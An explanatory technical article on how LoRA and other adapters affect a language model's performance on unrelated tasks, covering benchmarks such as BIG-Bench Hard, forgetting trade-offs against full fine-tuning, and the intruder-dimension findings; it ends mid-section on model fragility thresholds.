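# Side effects of parameter-efficient fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, and how to detect them

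## How adapters work and how side effects are measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, learned during training. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular task or domain by continuing the training on a smaller and narrower body of text, such as several thousand medical questions with their answers. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter.

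People train an adapter to improve a model's score on the target task, the one the training data represents. The adapted model will often receive other prompts too, and its performance on those can rise or fall even though the training data didn't cover them. Researchers disagree about how large these side effects usually are and whether they do more harm than good. It is also unclear how many of the reported changes are real, since many amount to a few percentage points on a test of a few hundred questions.

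### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so it needs a lot of memory and produces a separate copy of the model for each task. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning a model with 65 billion weights takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision of 16 bits per weight. One copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes 350 gigabytes of storage, so copies for a hundred tasks take 35 terabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reduces that storage to about 354 gigabytes by keeping one shared copy of GPT-3 and a hundred adapters of 35 megabytes each.

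Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, is now the commonest kind of adapter. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, and each matrix multiplies a vector of numbers that represents a piece of the text. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α/r)BA

where W has d rows and k columns and stays frozen. B is a tall, thin matrix with d rows and r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows and k columns, so that their product has the same shape as W. The number r is the rank, which the user picks and which is far smaller than d or k. The constant α, also the user's choice, sets the strength of the addition. For an input vector x the layer now computes Wx + (α/r)BAx, the old output plus a correction. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, which makes the product zero at first, so the adapted model begins as an exact functional copy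 of the starting model.

A matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is about 0.8 percent of the original number. The count grows in proportion to the rank, so at rank 256 it reaches 2,097,152, an eighth of the matrix's weights.

Rank limits how complex the change can be, since the correction can only move a layer's output along r independent directions. The size of the change is not limited by rank and depends on the values that A and B reach in training and on the factor α/r. With α fixed at 16, raising the rank from 16 to 64 cuts this factor from 1 to 0.25. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) set α to twice the rank, which keeps the factor at 2 for every rank.

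The user also decides which matrices to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only those in the attention blocks, the parts of the network that carry information between words. Dettmers and colleagues later found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a large model only when they adapted the feed-forward blocks too, and adapting every block has since become standard.

### Other kinds of adapter

The bottleneck adapter is older than LoRA. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) inserted small new layers into the network, each of which squeezes a vector down to a few dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to full size and adds it to the original vector. These layers were 0.5 to 8 percent of the size of the model. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced an adapter made of a short run of trained vectors, placed in front of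 the input as if they were extra words. For some tasks, it was enough to train a number of parameters equal to about 0.1 percent of those in the model. QLoRA is LoRA applied to a compressed model, whose frozen weights are stored at 4 bits each. Dettmers and colleagues used it to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on one graphics processor, in under 48 gigabytes of memory.

The meaning of "adapter" varies. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library, uses the word for any parameter-efficient, modular method, including methods that train a chosen subset of the existing weights without adding new ones. In practice, the choice of definition matters less than the variety suggests, because LoRA and its relatives dominate, as Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) observe in *PEFT-Bench*.

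### Why a small adapter reaches every prompt

Once attached, a LoRA adapter adds the term (α/r)BAx at every adapted layer, for every token of every prompt, whatever the prompt is about. An adapted matrix gives the same output as the original only if BAx is zero, for instance because x has no component along any of the r directions given by the rows of A. Training does not guarantee this for prompts outside the training data. Each layer passes its altered output to the next, so a small change early in the network can grow or fade before it reaches the answer. Prefix tuning also affects every prompt, because the trained vectors come before the whole text and, as Li and Liang point out, therefore affect every activation to their right.

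Detaching the adapter restores the starting model exactly, because the frozen weights have not changed. If a developer has merged a LoRA adapter by adding the product into W to save computing time, subtracting the same product recovers W, apart from rounding error. Houlsby and colleagues cited the frozen weights when they wrote that an adapted model "has perfect memory of previous tasks". This holds when a system loads only the right adapter for each task. A user who leaves a medical adapter in place and then asks for help with a logic puzzle may still see side effects, and the experiments on side effects test this kind of use.

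Detaching the adapter also gives those experiments a clean baseline, because researchers can run the same test on the same model with and without it. With QLoRA, removing the adapter leaves the compressed 4-bit model. Using the uncompressed original as the baseline instead would mix the effect of compression with the effect of training.

### Side effects, forgetting and positive transfer

A side effect is an improvement or decline in performance on an unrelated task caused by fine-tuning. Researchers usually estimate it by subtracting the starting model's score on the task from the adapted model's score. Forgetting is a loss of performance on something the starting model could do. In its extreme form, called catastrophic forgetting, a network loses earlier skills wholesale. Positive transfer is a gain on an unrelated task that results from training on the target task.

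Biderman and colleagues trained models on programming or mathematics and measured learning with a test from the same field. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests outside that field: HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a described event), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning by this measure. The average is a reasonable summary of general ability, but all three tests are multiple-choice, so it would miss a decline that only affected longer written answers.

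A task is unrelated if the training data was not chosen to teach its content or skill. This is a matter of degree, because tasks share vocabulary, formats and steps of reasoning. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained LoRA adapters on a few examples from reasoning puzzles. Training on puzzles about the order of five objects improved performance on the closely related three-object puzzles and did not worsen performance at sorting words alphabetically, a much less related task. Many tasks fall in between. For example, a logic test is partly related to training on school mathematics problems, because both require careful reading and working in steps.

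### BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is useful for studying side effects because it tests many different skills in one suite. It is drawn from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 contributors, according to Kearns (2026) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Suzgun and colleagues compiled BBH in 2022. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they first removed tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human baseline, or no simple scoring rule. They then removed every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater, which left 23 task types. Two of them, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, have versions with three, five and seven objects, so most studies count 27 subtasks.

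The questions are short and varied. In Boolean expressions, the model evaluates a formula such as "not ( True and False ) or False", which is true. In tracking shuffled objects, Dana, Omar and Priya might start with a red, a green and a white book respectively. Dana swaps with Priya, then Priya swaps with Omar, and the model has to say which book Omar now holds (the red one). In snarks, the model picks the sarcastic one of two nearly identical sentences, such as "A flat tyre in the rain, just what I wanted" and "A day off in the sun, just what I wanted".

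Most subtasks have 250 questions, but causal judgement has 187, snarks 178 and penguins in a table 146. All the subtasks together have 6,511. On a subtask of 250 questions, one answer changes the score by 0.4 percentage points. The number of answer options varies much more than the number of questions, so the chance level, which is the score expected from blind guessing, varies too. The table shows a selection of subtasks, with counts from Kearns.

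| Subtask | Questions | Answer options | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 250 | 2 | 50% |
| Snarks | 178 | 2 | 50% |
| Tracking shuffled objects (three) | 250 | 3 | 33% |
| Penguins in a table | 146 | 5 | 20% |
| Tracking shuffled objects (seven) | 250 | 7 | 14% |
| Geometric shapes | 250 | 11 | 9% |

Eight of the 23 task types have only two possible answers, so a score of 55 percent is close to chance on those but well above chance on geometric shapes. The chance levels are approximate because some questions offer fewer options than the number listed for their subtask. For example, Kearns lists six options for ruin names, a task about humorous misspellings, but the task's first question has four.

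Testers ask a model either for the answer alone (direct prompting) or for its reasoning followed by the answer (step-by-step, or chain-of-thought, prompting). EvalScope, a testing toolkit, uses a prompt that instructs the model to think step by step and end with "So the answer is" and the answer. Either kind of prompt can open with a few solved examples. Inspect Evals' *BBH*, a public implementation of the suite, offers three examples or none with either style. These details can change scores considerably. Akyürek and colleagues tested an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model with direct prompting, before any training of their own, and measured 40.9 percent with no examples and 50.5 percent with ten. A difference of that size could easily hide a side effect, so the two runs in a comparison must use the same prompt.

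Scoring usually uses exact match, in which a program extracts the answer from the model's output and compares it with the correct string. *State of What Art?* (2024) calls this rule "somewhat strict" but fair. A correct answer in an unexpected format counts as wrong, and Akyürek and colleagues wrote their own scoring program because existing ones extracted answers too poorly to measure performance without examples. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed to submissions in March 2025, instead turned the BBH tasks it used into multiple-choice questions. It took the option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, so every question received a valid answer. A model that has only learned a new answer format in fine-tuning can therefore lose points under exact match that it would keep under the leaderboard's rule.

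Published results often reduce the suite to one average. The simplest is the mean of the 27 subtask scores, which gives the smaller penguins in a table subtask the same weight as one with 250 questions. Pooling all 6,511 questions weights each question equally. Some averages first rescale each score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 100. With two answer options, this doubles every difference, so a fall from 80 to 75 percent becomes a fall from 60 to 50. All of these averages can hide side effects. A 10-point loss on one subtask lowers the simple mean by less than 0.4 points, and an equal gain on another subtask cancels it.

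Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) built *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a harder successor to BBH, because the best models already scored above 90 percent on BBH, which left little room to detect a gain. BBH can still detect both gains and losses in the smaller open models that people commonly fine-tune, such as the one Akyürek and colleagues used.

### Other benchmarks

Four more tests recur in the research on side effects.

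- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many academic and professional subjects.
- GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems, 1,319 of them in the test portion, and scores the final number.
- HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests supplied for its problem.
- IFEval gives instructions whose fulfilment a program can check, such as a required length or format.

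## The case that adapters leave unrelated abilities largely intact

People who expect small side effects usually argue that a low-rank adapter gives training less freedom to change the model than full fine-tuning does, so the model should stay closer to where it started and lose less of its original ability. A low-rank change can still be large, so the argument needs experimental support. Biderman and colleagues ran the best-known experiments, and later researchers often compare their own results with these.

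### The experiments on code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights and no instruction tuning, on either programming or mathematics. In each field they used both continued pretraining and instruction tuning. The continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw text, either Python code or mathematical web pages. The instruction tuning used questions with answers, either 73 million tokens of programming exercises or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems, for up to 16 epochs (passes through the data).

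"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 in each setting. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was tuned separately for each method. In instruction tuning, LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a shared rate would have put one method at a disadvantage. Learning was measured with HumanEval or GSM8K, and forgetting with the average score on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge.

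Instruction tuning on code produced the largest gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA. After 16 epochs, the three-test average was 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64. The tables omit the starting model's average, but it was probably close to that of lightly trained adapters, which scored about 0.65.

After four epochs, the rank-64 LoRA adapter had learned less than full fine-tuning but also forgotten less. It solved 41.7 percent of the HumanEval problems and kept a three-test average of 0.632, while full fine-tuning solved 47.0 percent and fell to 0.512. The rank-256 adapter solved 49.8 percent and kept an average of 0.631, 12 points above full fine-tuning, with no visible loss of learning. Its HumanEval score is best treated as a tie with full fine-tuning's, because they differ by fewer than five of the 164 problems. With more random sampling of programs, full fine-tuning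 scored higher on a single attempt.

In mathematics, the gap nearly disappeared at rank 256. After 16 epochs of instruction tuning, the three-test average was 0.559 with full fine-tuning and 0.567 with LoRA, and the GSM8K scores were 59.9 and 59.4 percent. With one trained model per condition, differences this small could easily come from randomness in training. LoRA at rank 16 retained more (0.596) but scored only 56.9 percent on GSM8K.

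Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems written in English are closer to the model's original training text, so further training has less to change. In the first version of their paper, they also suggested that GSM8K might be too easy a test to show the more advanced mathematics a model had learned.

A further test used a broader dataset, Tülu-v2-mix, whose roughly 326,000 examples include conversations, science, mathematics and code. Forgetting was mild for every method, and LoRA's advantage appeared only with longer training. After two epochs, full fine-tuning had the highest average across the three tests, at 0.660, while the adapters scored between 0.649 and 0.653. After six epochs, full fine-tuning had fallen to 0.621, below LoRA at rank 256 (0.629) and rank 16 (0.657).

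### Forgetting at equal learning

A model that changes less will forget less, and in the extreme case, an adapter that has learned nothing causes no forgetting. Biderman and colleagues call this trivial. It is more useful to compare models that have learned the same amount.

The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning uses trade-off curves. Each trained model is a point on a graph, with its target score on the vertical axis and its three-test average on the horizontal axis. Longer training usually moves a model up as it learns and left as it forgets. The points for one method at different training lengths form its curve. If LoRA and full fine-tuning share a curve, stopping full fine-tuning early would preserve as much as LoRA does. If LoRA's curve lies further to the right, LoRA preserves more at the same level of learning.

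The table pairs models from their results that had similar target scores or similar retention.

| Training | Model | Target score | Three-test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction tuning | LoRA rank 256, 4 epochs | 0.498 | 0.631 |
| Code, instruction tuning | Full fine-tuning, 4 epochs | 0.470 | 0.512 |
| Code, raw text | LoRA rank 256, 20 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.617 |
| Code, raw text | Full fine-tuning, 4 billion tokens | 0.218 | 0.599 |
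| Mathematics, instruction tuning | LoRA rank 256, 4 epochs | 0.625 | 0.599 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | Full fine-tuning, 2 epochs | 0.641 | 0.599 |
| Mathematics, raw text | LoRA rank 256, 20 billion tokens | 0.202 | 0.616 |
| Mathematics, raw text | Full fine-tuning, 20 billion tokens | 0.293 | 0.618 |

Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA can offer the better trade-off between learning and retention for code, and full fine-tuning for mathematics. On code, LoRA retained more than full fine-tuning at a similar level of learning, although on raw text it needed five times as much data to reach that level. On mathematics, full fine-tuning learned more at the same level of retention. In instruction tuning, LoRA's advantage on code depends on rank 256, because the lower ranks never scored high enough on HumanEval to compare.

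They were more cautious in their first version, writing that the two methods "seem to occupy the same Pareto curve", with some exceptions in code instruction tuning. In the final version, they call setting α to twice the rank crucial for high ranks and thank two readers for pointing this out.

The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning also depends on which learning rates are included. Biderman and colleagues used the rate that was best for the target task. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, repeated the mathematics instruction tuning on Llama-2-7B for one epoch with many learning rates. For any LoRA model, they could find a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. At lower learning rates, full fine-tuning also learned less and forgot less. When they kept only the best rate for learning, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues'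 pattern, so they regard the two sets of results as compatible. At this model size, they ran the comparison only on mathematics, where full fine-tuning already had the advantage, and the result for code has not been tested this way. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also reports less forgetting at lower learning rates for the same training loss.

Other comparisons in which the methods learned the new task about equally well have mixed results. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When trained on satellite photographs with LoRA, the model reached 95.2 percent accuracy on them and kept 86.4 percent of its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test of recognizing everyday objects and animals. With full fine-tuning, it reached 97.2 percent on the photographs but kept only 41.2 percent of its CIFAR-100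 accuracy.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports no such advantage for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, trained on four sets of questions. Across the four sets, LoRA learned 551 questions and forgot 705, while full fine-tuning learned 549 and forgot 703. But the learned and forgotten questions come from the same sets, so the experiment measures interference within a subject more than side effects on unrelated tasks.

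*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found that LoRA and full fine-tuning caused similar amounts of forgetting. Its explanation is that the starting models could already translate well, so training needed to change them less than it would for code. Biderman and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for mathematics. If this is right, LoRA's advantage should be largest when the new task is far from anything the model already does well.

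### Why a low-rank change might preserve more

Biderman and colleagues tested whether two other common restraints on training have the same effect on code: weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and attention dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention calculation during training. Models trained with either one learned and forgot about as much as with ordinary full fine-tuning, while models trained with LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot less. When each model wrote 50 programs for every HumanEval problem, the fully fine-tuned model produced fewer distinct programs than the starting model, and the LoRA model fell in between. Counting distinct programs is a crude measure, since two differently written programs can do the same thing, but the result fits the idea that LoRA stays nearer to the starting model.

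They then counted how many independent directions account for 90 percent of the change that full fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix. For continued pretraining on code, the number was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, even at the earliest checkpoint, and it grew with more data. LoRA therefore can't reproduce much of the change that full fine-tuning makes. This doesn't prove that the directions LoRA excludes cause the forgetting, and an equally good low-rank solution might exist that full fine-tuning doesn't find.

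Closeness to the original weights is also hard to define. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared six kinds of adapter on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, tuning the learning rate for each and using three seeds. They trained on 20,000 examples of mathematics or code and measured forgetting by how much worse the model became at predicting Wikipedia text. Across the settings they tested, LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. Two of the other methods rotate or reflect the weights to preserve geometric relations among them, but preserving those relations more closely did not reliably reduce forgetting.

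Where the change occurred seemed to matter more. In mathematics training, restoring the strongest directions of the original matrices reduced forgetting more, on average, than restoring weaker ones. Li and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, so their results favour LoRA only over other adapters.

Freezing most of the model may matter more than low rank. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, tested this by training BERT, an older and much smaller model used to classify text, on four tasks in turn: whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). Forgetting, the drop in accuracy on a task between the end of its own training and the end of later training, averaged 19.9 points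 over five seeds with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA at rank 8. On RoBERTa, a related model, the figures were 24.2 and 1.7.

In a separate experiment on BERT, Pandey varied how much of the model stayed frozen. Training only the last two layers, with 86.5 percent of the weights frozen, caused 14.8 points of forgetting. Training only the final classifier caused 3.1 points, close to the 2.6 for LoRA on every layer. He concludes that most of the benefit comes from freezing the weights.

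These figures are weak support for the wider case because the LoRA adapter may have learned very little. Final average accuracy was 64.5 percent with full fine-tuning and 59.5 percent with LoRA. With the points lost to forgetting added back, average accuracy immediately after each task was about 79 percent for full fine-tuning but only about 60 percent for LoRA. Always choosing the most common answer would also score about 60 percent on average across the four validation sets. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, and it may have been too low for LoRA.

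The results of an extension to six tasks fit this reading. Average forgetting with LoRA was 5.6 points, but accuracy on MRPC fell by about 36 to 37 points. About 68 percent of that task's validation pairs are paraphrases, so a model that switched from always answering yes to always answering no would lose about 37 points. The experiment also measures the loss of skills learned in earlier fine-tuning, which may be more fragile than abilities learned in pretraining.

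### The rank sweep on question answering

Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, started from instruction-tuned models, which is closer to the way many people use adapters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU, GSM8K or MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA applied only to the attention blocks, at ranks 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128.

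On the target tasks, the best LoRA rank beat full fine-tuning in all six combinations of model and dataset. On MMLU, for instance, Llama reached 57.4 percent with LoRA and 53.0 percent with full fine-tuning. Taking the best of five ranks favours LoRA. The researchers also held the learning rate constant, so full fine-tuning may not have had a suitable one. No single rank was best in all six combinations, and on MMLU the five ranks differed by less than one point for each model.

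One result gives qualified support to the idea that LoRA does less damage than full fine-tuning. Llama scored 81.7 percent on GSM8K before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K's training questions, it scored between 65.4 and 71.1 percent with LoRA, depending on rank, and 56.3 percent with full fine-tuning. Even with LoRA, the score fell by more than 10 points on the task that the training was supposed to improve.

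Rathore and colleagues also tested the LoRA models on tasks outside their training data, LegalQA (legal questions) and MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics problems).

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | LegalQA | 34.3% → 58.2% | 49.5% → 63.9% |
| MedMCQA | MathQA | 31.2% → 21.0% | 26.0% → 28.4% |
| MedMCQA | GSM8K | 81.7% → 74.4% | 58.3% → 77.5% |
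| GSM8K | MedMCQA | 45.5% → 46.5% | 11.3% → 26.6% |
| GSM8K | LegalQA | 34.3% → 34.5% | 49.5% → 57.0% |
| GSM8K | MathQA | 31.2% → 22.3% | 26.0% → 32.7% |

Nine of the twelve scores rose, but this may not mean that the underlying abilities improved, because some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. Qwen started at 11.3 percent on MedMCQA, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The scoring required an exact match with the correct answer string, so the starting model probably lost many points for the form of its answers. Training could then raise the score without adding any medical knowledge.

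The three losses, all on Llama, are harder to reconcile with the view that unrelated abilities stay largely intact. Medical training lowered its scores by 7 points on GSM8K and 10 on MathQA. These tests did not include full fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether LoRA protected the model better than full fine-tuning would have.

### How much "less" leaves

Someone deciding whether to use an adapter usually wants to know how the adapted model compares with the starting model, which a comparison with full fine-tuning doesn't show. In Biderman and colleagues' code experiment, blind guessing would average about 0.33 on the three forgetting tests, since HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge generally offer four options and WinoGrande two. If the starting model scored about 0.65, then after 16 epochs full fine-tuning had lost roughly three quarters of its advantage over guessing, while LoRA at rank 64 had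 lost much less, but still a little under half. After four epochs, LoRA had lost only about two points at rank 64 and almost nothing at rank 16.

Those small losses cover only part of what a model can do, because the three multiple-choice tests never require a written answer. After medical training, Llama's score fell on GSM8K, which requires several written steps. A three-test average like the one Biderman and colleagues used could have missed that drop.

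Their measure also leaves out instruction following, on which the evidence is mixed. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning scored about the same on IFEval, with neither consistently ahead. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found LoRA worse than full fine-tuning at both learning and retention. In one comparison, LoRA lost an average of 6.0 points across five outside tests, while full fine-tuning lost 1.9 or 4.7 depending on the training data. The largest gap was on IFEval, and the paper suggests intruder dimensions, which are strong new directions in the adapted weight matrices, as a possible cause.

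## The case that adapters can do real damage

An adapter can match full fine-tuning on the target task while changing the weights in a very different way. LoRA must fit everything it learns into a few directions, so it may change the model strongly along them, while full fine-tuning makes many weak changes. Some researchers argue that the strong changes interfere with what the model already knew, and that an adapter can therefore disturb unrelated behaviour, sometimes more than full fine-tuning does.

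The most detailed evidence comes from Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024). In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, they compared weight matrices before and after training and found what they call intruder dimensions. Researchers have also measured large performance losses in models adapted to Brazilian medicine and to the Hungarian language, but it is less clear that LoRA caused them.

### What an intruder dimension is

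Shuttleworth and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts. A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. The decomposition rewrites the matrix as a sum of channels:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each channel has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called a singular value. The channel takes the part of the input that lies along v, multiplies it by σ and outputs the result along u. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. Channels are conventionally listed from strongest to weakest, so the top few have the most influence on what the matrix does.

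Fine-tuning changes the matrix and therefore its channels. To find out whether a channel is new, Shuttleworth and colleagues compare its direction with the original ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles (the sign doesn't matter here). A direction y in the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if its highest similarity to any original direction x is below a threshold ε:

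maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε

They count intruders as follows:

1. Decompose the original matrix and the fine-tuned one.
2. Take the k strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix. The main results use k = 10.
3. Compare each of these with every output direction of the original matrix, including the weak ones.
4. Count a direction as an intruder if all its similarities are below ε.
5. Repeat this for every matrix in the model and add up the counts.

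In a large space, a vector can differ from every one of the original directions, even though they form a complete perpendicular set, because it can have only a small component along each. In n dimensions, its similarity to the closest direction can be as low as 1/√n. That limit is about 0.71 in two dimensions, but only about 0.016 for a matrix with 4096 rows.

For example, suppose a matrix has nine channels, one along each of nine axes, with strengths 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 1. Training then adds a channel of strength 20 that points equally along all nine axes, so its similarity to each is 1/3. The strongest direction of the new matrix has a singular value of about 25.3, and its similarity to any original direction is at most 0.40. This is below an ε of 0.5, so the direction counts as an intruder. The other eight directions have shifted, but each still has a similarity of at least 0.68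 to one of the originals.

If the added channel has a strength of only 1, the strongest direction keeps a similarity of 0.99 to the original strongest one, so there is no intruder. Training that adds a strength of 20 along the first axis also produces no intruder, because it only raises an existing strength from 9 to 29. An intruder therefore appears only when the change is both strong and unlike the existing strong directions.

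### Where intruders appear

Shuttleworth and colleagues examined RoBERTa-base, a small model that they trained on six text classification tasks, Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code or mathematics, and some public chat models made by other people. LoRA models had intruders among their ten strongest directions at ranks up to 256 on Llama-2-7B, while fully fine-tuned models almost never did. A mathematics adapter with a rank of 2048 had none, which suggests that low rank is part of the cause.

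Training on code is an exception. When Shuttleworth and colleagues checked all the directions of each matrix instead of the top ten, full fine-tuning and LoRA had produced similar numbers of intruders. The clear difference between the methods is in the strongest directions.

*VeFA* (2025) also reports intruders in LoRA models, using a larger version of RoBERTa and six language tasks. It adds that the number of intruders in a layer doesn't always track the amount of change they carry, so the count is only a rough guide to how much the layer has changed.

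*The Intruder Threshold* (2026) proposes an explanation for the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Xie and Alanwar trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both ways on the same data. Full fine-tuning spread its change to a matrix over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama, so no single direction was strong enough to become an intruder. LoRA put a comparable amount of change into at most r directions, where r is the rank.

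### Shrinking the intruders

Longer training may both add intruders and increase forgetting, without one causing the other. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested for causation by editing models after training. In each matrix with an intruder, they multiplied the strongest intruder's singular value by a factor λ, with no further training. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder.

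They then measured accuracy on the target task and the model's loss on a sample of text similar to the pretraining data. A higher loss means the model predicts the text less well, and they measured forgetting as the increase in this loss during fine-tuning. The table shows some results of halving the intruders (λ = 0.5). Both columns give relative changes, so −45% for forgetting means that the edit undid 45 percent of the increase in loss.

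| Model and target task | LoRA rank | Target accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, spotting duplicate questions | 8 | −0.6% | −45.0% |
| RoBERTa, whether one sentence follows from another | 8 | −0.6% | −19.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −6.6% | −40.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 16 | −0.6% | −24.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 256 | −1.3% | −10.2% |

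In the best-known example, setting λ to 0.3 in the rank-256 mathematics adapter reduced its forgetting by a third and its accuracy by 0.1 percent. The same edit to the rank-16 mathematics adapter reduced forgetting by 46.5 percent but also reduced accuracy by 15 percent, so the intruders in that model were helping with the target task. A gentler edit, with λ at 0.9, reduced the rank-16 adapter's forgetting by about a tenth without lowering its accuracy.

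On RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues also shrank a neighbouring direction of similar strength that came from the original model. Forgetting increased, and target accuracy fell more than when they shrank the intruder. Strengthening the intruders also increased forgetting. These controls are good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting.

These results don't support the paper's stronger claim that forgetting is "vastly localized" to the intruders. In nearly every setting, more than half of the forgetting remained no matter how far the researchers shrank the intruders. Some of the remainder may have come from weaker intruders, since they edited only one per matrix. A given fall in loss is also hard to convert into benchmark points, because a model can become worse at predicting web text without getting many more questions wrong.

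### When LoRA forgets more than full fine-tuning

In most of their experiments, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, as Biderman and colleagues had. This held on RoBERTa even when the two methods reached about the same accuracy on the target task. But the result depended on the training settings.

Rank-8 adapters trained on RoBERTa with different learning rates, but otherwise identical settings, had similar accuracy on the target task after five epochs. Those trained at higher learning rates had more intruders and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. Across these runs, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting was 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. On the Llama-2-7B models it was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with target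 accuracy in either case, so a developer who looked only at the target score would not have noticed the forgetting.

The choice of α also mattered. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared adapters with α set to twice the rank and adapters with α fixed at 8. Target accuracy was nearly the same. For example, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, rank 64 adapters scored 87.2 percent with the larger α and 86.7 percent with the smaller one. But with α fixed at 8, even high-rank adapters had many intruders and caused more forgetting.

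This is surprising because a smaller α reduces the factor α/r that multiplies the adapter's output. It seems to happen because the high-rank adapters stopped using most of their rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues estimated how many directions each change occupied. For a rank-768 adapter, the estimate was above 100 when α was twice the rank and below 50 when α was 8. The smaller α concentrated the change in fewer directions, which produces intruders.

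The damage can also build up. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging the adapter into the model after each task and starting a new one. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but LoRA then lost its earlier skills faster, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. They conclude that people who need several skills should keep the adapters separate instead of merging them.

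Pandey found the opposite on BERT, where LoRA caused almost no forgetting over four tasks. But his LoRA models may have learned very little to begin with, while Shuttleworth and colleagues trained their models to similar accuracy with both methods. Their result is therefore the better guide to adapters that have learned each task. Both experiments used small classification models rather than modern chat models.

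### Why some models are more fragile

Xie and Alanwar looked for intruders in newer models by training rank-256 adapters on mathematics problems, with the same settings for each model. Intruders appeared in 91 percent of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B, in 8 to 17 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and in none in OLMo-2-7B. Mistral's score on HellaSwag fell from 62.6 to 53.4 percent.

They explain the differences with a threshold for each matrix, which they compute from its original singular values. An intruder should appear when

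(α/r) × σ₁(BA) > θ

where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the adapter's product BA and θ is the threshold. The left side is the strength of the adapter's strongest direction. Anything that makes this direction stronger, including a higher learning rate or a different α, moves the matrix closer to its threshold.

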